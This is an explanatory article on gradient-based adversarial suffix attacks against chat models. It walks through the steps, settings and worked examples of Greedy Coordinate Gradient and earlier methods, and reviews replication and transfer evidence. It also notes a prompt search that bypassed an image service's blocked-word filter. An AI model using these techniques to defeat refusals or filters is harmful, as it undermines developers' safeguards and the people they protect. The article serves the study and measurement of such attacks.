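# Gradient-based adversarial prompts for language models: the original methods and the replication record

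## What is a gradient-based adversarial prompt?

A gradient-based adversarial prompt is text that a computer search has tuned to make a language model give a response its developers trained it to withhold. The search uses the model's gradients, the derivatives that measure how its output would change if its input changed slightly. The result is usually an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string of words, word fragments and punctuation that the attacker adds after an ordinary request. People also write "jailbreaks" by hand, using role-play or a cover story to get past a chatbot's refusal. A gradient search relies on computing time and access to the model's internals instead of the writer's ingenuity.

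Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They reported suffixes that worked on many requests and carried over to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. Later studies have confirmed some of these results and disputed the rest, and a fair amount of the dispute is about what counts as a suffix "working".

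### Tokens, templates and refusals

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in July 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers learned during training, and then does arithmetic on the embeddings to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. To write a reply, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

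The probability of a whole phrase is therefore a product. For an input x and a phrase of k tokens y₁ to yₖ:

p(y₁, …, yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

A chatbot puts the user's text into a chat template, which adds special tokens that mark who is speaking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model's input starts with a marker for the system message, which holds the developer's instructions (here, to answer like a pirate). Another marker then opens the user's turn, and a closing marker follows the question. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which cues the model to start generating.

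The attacker controls only the text inside the user's turn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes the attack much harder than in earlier work that let the attacker choose the tokens immediately before the reply. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different marker sequences for the same role in different model families. Formatting can also change how safe a model appears, so an attack result applies to a model and its template together. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested distilled models, which learn by copying another model's outputs, and found that the size of their measured safety loss depended substantially on the format.

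After pretraining, a language model only continues text, and developers train it to refuse requests in two main ways. The first is fine-tuning on example conversations, which raises the probability of the example replies, so the model learns to imitate any refusals among them. The second is preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that assigns each reply a score r, so that the probability of reply A beating reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

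*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) divides open models into preference-optimised and fine-tuned-only groups. The first contains the Llama 2 chat models, Google's Gemma and Starling. The second includes Vicuna and Koala, which learned largely by imitating other chatbots' replies. The difference in training matters a great deal under attack, but it may not be visible when the models are given plain requests. A model that Meade and colleagues fine-tuned on Llama 2's replies gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, compared with 1.0% for Starling.

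### What the gradient measures, and why text is awkward

The search minimizes a number based on a target response, which is typically an agreement such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The target needs to cover only the opening words, because Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins a harmful reply tends to continue it. Specifying the whole answer in advance would be impractical, since many answers are acceptable and the attacker may not know any of them. Zou and colleagues explain that the restatement matters because a suffix aimed only at "Sure" could succeed by effectively telling the model "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would then agree without answering the original request.

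The loss is the negative logarithm of the target response's probability. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to discuss teapots, and the target begins with the three tokens "Sure", "," and "here". If these tokens have invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.0045 and the loss is 5.4. If changing one suffix token raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged, the product becomes 0.09 and the loss falls to 2.4.

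An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, whereas ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and then adjusts them. For each number in the input, the attacker's gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly.

For images, the gradient is nearly all an attacker needs. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image. Image files round brightness to a few hundred levels, but these are so close together that the rounding hardly matters. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues did this to four open models that accept pictures alongside text. Within 500 steps, they could make each model produce toxic phrases of their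 choosing, with a 100% success rate. The best text attack they tried, which could alter 30 tokens, succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna.

Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token is one per cent of the way from "teapot" to "kettle". To get a usable gradient, researchers write each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, gives the token's embedding. The loss is then a smooth function of the one-hot vector, although only vectors with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere correspond to real text.

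Differentiating gives one number per vocabulary entry at each position. By the chain rule, the number for token v is

g(v) = e(v) · ∇L

where e(v) is the embedding of v and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding currently in that position. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is g(b) − g(a). One backward pass through the model therefore ranks every possible replacement at every position, which is a remarkable bargain. A 20-token suffix over Llama 2's vocabulary has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, and even the single-token changes to a given suffix number roughly 640,000.

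A derivative gives the effect of very small changes, but swapping a token is a large change, so the estimate can be badly off. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to shortlist swaps, then measures the true loss for a sample of them.

An attack can optimise embeddings freely, as it would pixels, but then rounding each one to the nearest real token tends to break the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that rounding typically moved an adversarial embedding too far for the attack to work.

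An earlier experiment, on harmless tasks, shows how loose the link between an embedding and its nearest words can be. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimised a short sequence of embeddings to make GPT-2 perform a classification task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, while also pulling the embeddings towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. On film reviews, accuracy averaged 91.9%, against 92.4% without the pull, and the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text with a 98% overlap score. Results on four other datasets were similar, if a little weaker. An embedding that works well may therefore correspond to no text that would do the same job, so someone who can only type into a chat window may be unable to reproduce its effect.

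### Access and success rates

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Papers on adversarial suffixes use the term more loosely, to mean access to a model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. GCG needs gradients, so to use it against a closed commercial model, an attacker optimises the suffix on an open model (the source model) and then tries it on the closed one (the target model). A suffix is said to transfer if it works on a model that was not used to optimise it.

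The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which an attack is judged successful. The judge may be a list of telltale phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and it can be wrong. For example, Carlini and colleagues searched replies for toxic words, so they counted a success when Vicuna's reply contained profanity followed by a statement that it was kidding.

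A raw success rate also counts harmful answers the model would have given without the suffix. Meade and colleagues found that Koala, with no suffix, answered harmfully on 32% of their sample of AdvBench, the set of harmful strings and requests published with GCG. If a suffix raised that to 40%, the raw rate would overstate its effect fivefold, since the suffix added only 8 percentage points. They therefore report ΔASR, the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and set negative values to zero.

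### Three claims in one

"The suffix works" can mean any of the following:

1. It works on the source model, for the requests that the search used.
2. It works on requests that the search did not use. This makes it a universal suffix.
3. It works on other models. This is transfer.

Universality and transferability are logically separate claims. A suffix might unlock one model for almost any request but fail on another model, or it might work on a dozen models for only a single request. NIST calls an attack "universal" if it works on a range of queries and "transferable" if it works on models beyond the one where it was found. Not everyone follows this usage. Meade and colleagues, for example, deny in their title that suffixes are universal, but they mean universal across models. Their results largely support universality in GCG's sense, since suffixes optimised on fine-tuned-only models usually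 worked on new requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates support a conclusion about attacks or models only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. By that standard, a study that finds a lower success rate using a different judge and different requests has not necessarily failed to replicate the original claim.

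To replicate success on the source model, a study should keep the original weights, chat template, requests, suffix length, search budget and judge, and rerun the search from several random starts. Trying a published suffix is a much weaker test of the method because it checks only one string. It also matters whether the search optimized a separate suffix for each request or a single suffix for 25 requests at once, since Zou and colleagues reported the two experiments separately.

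Testing for universality requires held-out requests, which should differ in substance from those used in the search. This is hard to ensure with AdvBench because, as Meade and colleagues note, 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb", so a held-out request may be close to a rewording of one used in the search. They used a less repetitive selection of 50 requests, optimising on half and testing on the other half. They also tested on four other sets, covering subjects such as hate speech and political controversy.

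A transfer test applies a fixed suffix to a different model, which must have no influence on which suffix the researchers pick. Zou and colleagues tested transfer on 388 requests that had not been used to optimise the suffix, so both the request and the model changed. Meade and colleagues ran their main transfer test on the same requests they had optimised on, so only the model changed. This gives the suffix its best chance of working, which makes the failures they report stronger evidence against transfer.

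One suffix that works on one other model is enough to show that transfer can happen, but showing that GCG dependably produces such suffixes takes more evidence. Meade and colleagues call the method unreliable if most runs yield no good suffix, and call transfer inconsistent if a suffix fails on most other models. They ask researchers to report how many runs they made and to test on many models. In their own study, they made three runs per source model and used 13 open models. Claims about commercial chatbots are harder to confirm or refute, because a provider can patch a model or add filters without telling anyone. A suffix that fails on such a chatbot today may well have worked when it was first reported.

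## How did researchers search for adversarial text before GCG?

Most of GCG's parts come from earlier work, some of which was unrelated to jailbreaks. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers used gradients to fool news classifiers, to find out what language models knew and to write prompts for image generators. Some of their methods kept real tokens throughout and used the gradient to choose replacements. Others searched through continuous values and converted the result back into text.

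### Swapping tokens

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, tried to make a classifier mislabel news stories by changing a few characters. Their method starts with a story, its correct label and the classifier's weights, and looks for the character swap that would most increase the loss on the correct label. It ranks the swaps with the same gradient estimate that GCG later used for its shortlist. If a and b have embeddings e_a and e_b, replacing a with b changes the loss by about

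ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "teapot" at (0.2, 0.5) and "kettle" at (0.6, 0.1), and the gradient at "teapot" were (−3, 1). Replacing "teapot" with "kettle" changes the embedding by (0.4, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is −1.2 − 0.4 = −1.6. A jailbreak search would shortlist this swap because it should lower the loss on the target response. HotFlip aims to raise the loss, so it favors swaps with large positive estimates.

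HotFlip uses beam search to combine multiple swaps. It keeps several partly altered texts (ten in the main experiment), recomputes the gradient for each, and extends those with the highest total estimated gains.

The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from World to Science and Technology. The attack barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

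Swapping whole words worked much less well, yielding only 41 altered film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. But the rules were strict, requiring each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, since changing "good" to "bad" also changes the right answer. A jailbreak suffix doesn't have to preserve meaning, so the low yield is weak evidence of how well word swaps can work there.

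Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning and looked for a short string, or trigger, that would produce a chosen prediction when attached to any input. The search starts from filler such as "the the the", attaches it to a batch of inputs and averages the gradient over the batch, which favors swaps that help on many inputs. Working from left to right, it shortlists perhaps 20 tokens for each position, measures the true loss for each and keeps the best few strings. Measuring more candidates greatly improved the results.

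Sometimes a single added word could cause a model to fail. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" made a model label 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label in the training data, so the search had found a shortcut the model had learned from that data.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked text generation, which is closer to what GCG does. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. With this trigger, 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2 of 100 with the trigger's most obviously relevant token alone. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome refusals.

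*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same search, but to measure what models had learned before any fine-tuning rather than to attack them. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks. The method takes labelled examples and a template, such as a film review followed by several trigger tokens and a blank. Each label has its own set of words, and its score is the total probability that the model gives those words in the blank.

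At each step, AutoPrompt picks one trigger position and scores every token w in the vocabulary by e_w · ∇log p(label), where e_w is the token's embedding. The formula omits the current token's embedding, which would shift every score equally and so not change the ranking. AutoPrompt then runs the model once for each of the top k tokens, with k usually between 10 and 100, and keeps the best. These checks use a different batch of examples from the one used to make the shortlist, which helps to weed out swaps that work only on the first batch. The trigger search had already checked candidates exactly, but AutoPrompt does so without a beam search.

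With a handwritten prompt, RoBERTa labelled 85.2% of film reviews correctly. AutoPrompt used a gradient search to improve accuracy rather than to attack the model, but the search still produced gibberish. Placing "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank raised accuracy to 91.4%.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find a model's rare failures before its release. Their algorithm, ARCA, can search for a prompt x and an output o together, by maximising

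φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

φ scores the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt with an English continuation, and the second term favours outputs the model would actually produce. The constant λ balances the two terms. ARCA cycles through the tokens, updating one at a time.

The earlier methods take the gradient only at the token currently in the position, which makes the estimate unreliable for distant tokens. ARCA instead tries k random tokens in the position, takes the gradient at each and averages them:

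score(v) = e_v · (1/k) Σⱼ ∇F(vⱼ)

where F is the quantity to maximise. Jones and colleagues averaged 32 gradients, then measured the 32 highest-scoring tokens exactly. When the output can change too, ARCA makes a second correction. The gradient at an output token captures its effect on later tokens, but misses how likely the model is to write that token in the first place. ARCA calculates this missing part exactly with one forward pass.

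In the main test, the search had to find a prompt that made GPT-2 produce a particular toxic phrase. For three-token phrases, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. These rates exclude phrases that no method could produce. With those included, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Because the target phrase was fixed, ARCA's lead came entirely from averaging the gradients.

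### Searching through continuous values

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimised a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. (Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, had already used a probabilistic framework to attack text classifiers.) Their method, GBDA, gives every vocabulary token an adjustable number θ at each position. Drawing an actual token at random would break the chain of derivatives, so GBDA uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax:

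π_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

The g terms are random noise, and the temperature T controls how far the result blends tokens. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings, for example 90% "teapot" and 10% "kettle", so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the θ values. Afterwards, the attacker draws real texts from the distribution and tries them until one works.

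GBDA also penalises text that is unlikely under a language model or that strays from the original meaning. Guo and colleagues thought universal triggers were too easy for a human reader to notice, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) adds that simple heuristics can detect them. With up to 100 draws per text, GBDA cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

It did far worse when Jones and colleagues used it to elicit specific phrases from GPT-2, succeeding only 4% of the time on the three-token test. This task is much harder than causing a misclassification, because a classifier with four labels has three possible wrong answers, while a three-token phrase is one of more than 100 trillion possible outputs.

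*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposed PEZ, which keeps two versions of the prompt: a sequence of freely adjustable embeddings and the real tokens nearest to them. At each step, PEZ calculates the gradient at the real tokens but applies the update to the adjustable embeddings. The final prompt contains only real tokens.

In PEZ, the second copy lets small steps add up until the nearest token changes. Wallace and colleagues had tried moving an embedding and rounding it to the nearest token after every step, and found this slower than estimating swaps. Rounding after every step undoes any step too small to reach a new token. The idea of keeping a second copy comes from work on training neural networks with binary weights.

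Wen and colleagues mainly used PEZ to find text that described a given picture, so that an image generator could produce similar ones. On one large image collection, eight-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the original picture, almost matching the 0.707 of a tool that used about 77 tokens and a bank of more than 100,000 phrases. They also used PEZ to get around a safeguard. The image service Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to protect a famous photograph, but PEZ found a prompt without that word that reproduced the picture.

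With PEZ's prompts, GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for a baseline labelled AutoPrompt. But that baseline rounds after every gradient step and skips the exact check of a shortlist, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original AutoPrompt.

### Early signs of transfer

Researchers in several of these studies tested their strings on other models. On the sentence-comparison task, Wallace and colleagues found trigger words using two models and tested them on a third. The third model's accuracy dropped from 90.9% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. All three models were trained on the same dataset, though, and probably learned the same shortcuts from it.

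Transfer was less consistent for question answering, where the trigger had to make a model give an answer chosen in advance. The trigger for "who" questions worked 48% of the time on its source model but between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. Wallace and colleagues then optimised triggers on two copies of the source model trained from different random starts. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, this raised seven of the nine success rates on other models but usually lowered success on the source model. They also raised the "why" trigger's success on one target model from 50% to 73% by deleting tokens, but they chose the deletions by querying that same model, so the higher figure does not measure transfer alone.

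Their racist trigger transferred from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 345-million-parameter version with little loss, as the share of explicitly racist samples fell from 63% to 58%. Transfer between two sizes of the same model is about the easiest kind. Wen and colleagues optimised the PEZ prompts on GPT-2 Large, and these transferred to OPT-6.7B, a larger model from a different developer, where they raised accuracy on film reviews from 58.7% with the bare template to 72.4%.

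GBDA's transfer figures look even stronger, but its attacker could keep guessing, which is much easier than relying on a single fixed suffix. Guo and colleagues optimised a distribution over texts using GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 samples from it on BERT for each news story, stopping at BERT's first mistake. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, after an average of 107 tries per story.

Jones and colleagues ran the test that most resembles later attacks on commercial chatbots. They took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic two-token phrases and tried them on davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only through its servers. Davinci-002 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for 20%. Some agreement is expected because a few of ARCA's toxic completions are ordinary English, such as "losers" after "winners and", which any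 competent language model would supply.

### The attacks meet chat models

None of the models used to optimise these strings had been trained to refuse. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on a model that had been. They considered ARCA stronger than HotFlip and the trigger search. They started with harmless conversations from a public dataset, cut each off after a random number of turns and chose a toxic phrase of one to three tokens for the model to produce. The attacker could insert 30 tokens before or after the user's question.

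| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues call both attacks "largely ineffective". This is fair for Vicuna, the only one of the three models with any safety training, but not for ARCA on the other two. On LLaMA, ARCA's success rate was 30 times higher when its tokens came after the question.

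Vicuna's low numbers could mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find strings that would work. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions. They took a fragment of text from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 generated next. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but it may generate a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [". They made the rarest observed continuation the target and tested whether each attack could find an input that produced it.

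ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 31% and 10%. The puzzles were built so that brute force had already solved every one, which means the attacks missed solutions that existed. An attack's failure on Vicuna was therefore not evidence that the model was safe.

The puzzles were hard because the target had a probability of only about one in a million. With Jones and colleagues' settings, ARCA would evaluate at most 16,000 candidates for a ten-token prompt, and that many blind guesses would solve fewer than 2% of such puzzles. So the gradients were probably helping, though not enough. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 for these puzzles because brute force takes so much computation, but they argue that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to do better on a harder one.

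These results show that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable. As evidence of vulnerability, Carlini and colleagues pointed to their image attacks, which had succeeded every time. The models in those attacks convert a picture into vectors and process them alongside the token embeddings, so some inputs in that space do produce harmful text. But an image can produce vectors that match no token, so it was still unknown whether any sequence of real tokens could do the same. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against aligned models, but said they could not prove it.

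Zou and colleagues released GCG the following month. It modifies AutoPrompt to consider swaps at every position in each step, instead of at one position at a time.

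## How does Greedy Coordinate Gradient work?

GCG starts from a filler suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token per step, which is why it is called "coordinate". It is "greedy" because it takes the best replacement found so far without planning ahead.

### The objective

For a request x, a suffix s and a target response of H tokens, y₁ to y_H, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

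L(s) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x, s) = −Σₕ log p(yₕ | x, s, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁)

The search changes only the tokens of s, while the chat template and the request stay fixed. To calculate L, the software places the target after the prompt and computes the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. This takes one forward pass and doesn't require the model to generate a reply, so GCG can score hundreds of suffixes at every step.

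The target is a response that agrees to the request and restates it. For "Describe a teapot", it might be "Sure, here is a description of a teapot". Zou and colleagues note that targeting only the first token had often been enough in attacks on models that accept images.

An example with invented numbers shows why the target in a text attack needs to restate the request as well as begin with "Sure". Suppose one suffix amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke". It raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.9, but the rest of the target then has a probability of only 0.001, because the model is about to tell a joke. A second suffix raises "Sure" to 0.3 and leaves the rest of the target at 0.6. The joke suffix has a lower loss on the first token (0.1 against 1.2) but a higher loss on the whole target (7.0 against 1.7), so the search selects the second suffix, which keeps the model responding to the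 request.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, ran GCG with the shorter target "Sure, here is", which doesn't mention the request. In one case they asked a model for a harmful script and it wrote harmless code instead, apparently because the suffix contained programming terms. They did not rerun the search with a longer target, so the case illustrates the risk of a shorter target but doesn't show that it caused the mismatch.

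A reply that begins by restating the request may still be harmless. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a suffix that gave Google's Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting with the target, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent, meaning that a lower loss does not always make an attack more successful. The objective also does not reward a suffix for making the model comply after "Certainly!" if the target begins with "Sure".

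Zou and colleagues set a stricter task for the harmful strings in AdvBench. The adversarial tokens make up the entire user message, and the model must reproduce the whole target string exactly. Low loss is therefore a much more reliable sign of a successful attack in this task.

### One step of the search

If computing time were free, GCG would measure the loss for every possible single-token replacement and take the best. It approximates this as follows:

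1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current suffix. This gives the gradient with respect to each position's one-hot vector, which is one number per vocabulary token.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. Pick a position at random, pick a token at random from its shortlist, and copy the suffix with that one swap made. Repeat until there are B copies.
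4. Measure L for each copy with a forward pass.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new current suffix.

Giving each position its own shortlist stops a few positions with large gradients from crowding out the rest.

### A worked example

This example uses the model whose developer trained it never to discuss teapots, with the request and target above. The suffix has two positions and the vocabulary has four tokens, so there are 16 possible suffixes. This table gives an invented true loss for each. A real attacker would never have such a table, but it makes the search easy to follow.

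| First token | Second: "!" | Second: "please" | Second: "kettle" | Second: "spout" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "!" | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| "please" | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| "kettle" | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| "spout" | 6.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The search starts at "! !", where the loss is 6.0 and the target has a probability of about 1 in 400. Let the embeddings be (0, 0) for "!", (0.4, −0.3) for "please", (1, 0) for "kettle" and (1.5, 2) for "spout". Let the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding be (−2, 0) in the first position and (−1, 0) in the second. Multiplying each change in embedding by the gradient gives the estimates:

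| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token to "spout" | −3.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| First token to "kettle" | −2.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| First token to "please" | −0.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Second token to "spout" | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Second token to "kettle" | −1.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Second token to "please" | −0.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

With k = 2, the shortlist at both positions is "spout" and "kettle". With B = 3, GCG tests three of the four possible swaps. Suppose it draws "spout" and "kettle" in the first position and "spout" in the second. Their true losses are 6.6, 3.9 and 4.9, so GCG keeps "kettle !", which raises the target's probability to about 1 in 50.

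The gradient ranked "spout" in the first position highest, yet that swap would have left the attacker worse off than before. The estimate can be written as

ΔL ≈ ‖e_v − e_a‖ · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

where e_a and e_v are the embeddings of the old and new tokens and θ is the angle between the change in embedding and the gradient. "Kettle" lies 1 unit from "!", exactly in the direction in which the loss falls fastest (cos θ = −1). "Spout" lies well off that direction (cos θ = −0.6) but is 2.5 units away, and the extra distance is enough to give it the better score. *TAO-Attack* (2026) criticises GCG's ranking on these grounds, since a long step in a poor direction can outrank a short step in a good one.

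### How good does the gradient have to be?

*ADAPT* (2026) measured how noisy the ranking is when searching for prompts that activate chosen features inside a language model. A large share of the sampled swaps were only marginally better than would otherwise be expected, but the highest ranks occasionally contained disproportionately good ones. *ADAPT* drew its candidates from the top 1,024 tokens, a longer shortlist than GCG normally uses, and its prompts weren't meant to get past refusals. Still, a ranking like this is useful to a method that tests hundreds of candidates and needs only one to be good.

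*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) provides other evidence by deliberately replacing GCG's gradient with a less accurate estimate. It fitted a linear formula to predict the gradient from numbers the model already computes during a forward pass, and kept the exact loss check. In a related attack that changed embeddings directly, such predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the true gradient, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

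Predicted gradients worked about as well as exact ones. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of test requests, the success rate against Llama 2 7B was 19.4% with predicted gradients and 17.2% with exact ones. Against Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the rates were 50.9% and 49.4%. These differences are well within the margin of error. The runs lasted only 25 steps and used the top 64 tokens at each position, so the rates are weak evidence of what a full-length search would achieve.

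Ciosek and colleagues also tried one random suffix per request, which succeeded 8.1% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.9% on Qwen2.5-3B. Some of those requests may have worked without any suffix. This comparison rules out the idea that any gibberish will do. But the random suffixes involved no search, so it doesn't show how well GCG would do if it tested random swaps and still kept the best. The exact check may contribute more to GCG's success than the method's name suggests.

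### The real scale

Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives:

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible swaps at each step | 20 × 31,999 | about 640,000 |
| Shortlisted swaps at each step | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Candidates tested at each step | B | 512 |
| Candidates tested in a run | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |

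GCG is therefore much less greedy than its name suggests. It tests about a tenth of its shortlist, so even the top-ranked swap at a given position has only about a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the draws are independent, roughly 25 of the 512 candidates will be duplicates. Sampling has an advantage over always testing the top 25 or so swaps at each position, because the search will try different swaps if it returns to the same suffix.

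GCG makes one change to AutoPrompt: it considers replacements at every position in each step, rather than at only one. In the teapot example, if AutoPrompt picked the second position, the best loss available from its shortlist would be 4.9, whereas GCG found 3.9 by considering both positions. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" and found that it made GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt for the same number of tests per step.

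Both methods used the same settings, k = 256 and B = 512, but these put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. With 256 shortlisted tokens, a single position allows only 256 different swaps, so at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 tests must have been repeats if it ran as described. A longer shortlist would have made better use of the 512 tests, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since AutoPrompt would still have considered swaps at only one position per step.

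The 512 forward passes take up most of the computing time in each step, since the gradient needs only one backward pass. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a later and faster implementation, reduces this time by storing the model's calculations for the text before the suffix, which is the same for every candidate.

Its defaults are k = 256, B = 512 and 250 steps, which is half the number of steps in the original experiments. The main example in its documentation runs for 500 steps but tests only 64 candidates per step, for a total of 32,000, an eighth of the original budget. The strength of the search can therefore differ greatly between studies that report using GCG.

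### One suffix for many requests and models

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target. It can add up losses from several source models too. Ciosek and colleagues write the general objective as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ λₘⱼ Lₘⱼ(s)

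where Lₘⱼ is the loss on request j for model m, and λₘⱼ is an optional weight. The steps are the same as before, except that GCG ranks tokens by the sum of the gradients and picks the winner by the sum of the losses.

Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues clip each one to unit norm, shrinking it to length 1. Suppose the gradients for "kettle" and "please" are (−8, 6) on one request and (0.6, −0.8) on another. Their plain sum is (−7.4, 5.2), so the first request alone determines the ranking and "kettle" ranks well ahead. After clipping, the first gradient becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and the sum is (−0.2, −0.2), a tie. Clipping affects only the shortlist. GCG picks the winning candidate using the raw losses, so a request whose loss changes a lot still carries more weight.

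GCG also starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising on every request from the start. A plausible reason is that the early steps don't combine 25 competing gradients while the suffix is still filler. But a search can stall. If the suffix never succeeds on the fourth request, the other 21 are never used in the optimisation, even though the attacker nominally used 25.

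Using several source models is simple if they share a tokenizer, because each gradient then has one entry per vocabulary token, in the same order, and the entries can be added directly. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B share a tokenizer. A method that optimised embeddings would be harder to apply even to these two, because their embeddings differ in length (4,096 numbers for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 13B). The tokenizers need to match only during the search. The finished suffix is text, so an attacker can send it to a model with any tokenizer.

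For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues ran this version three times on 25 requests. Two runs used the same two Vicuna models but different random seeds. The third added two sizes of Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA. From each run they took the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps.

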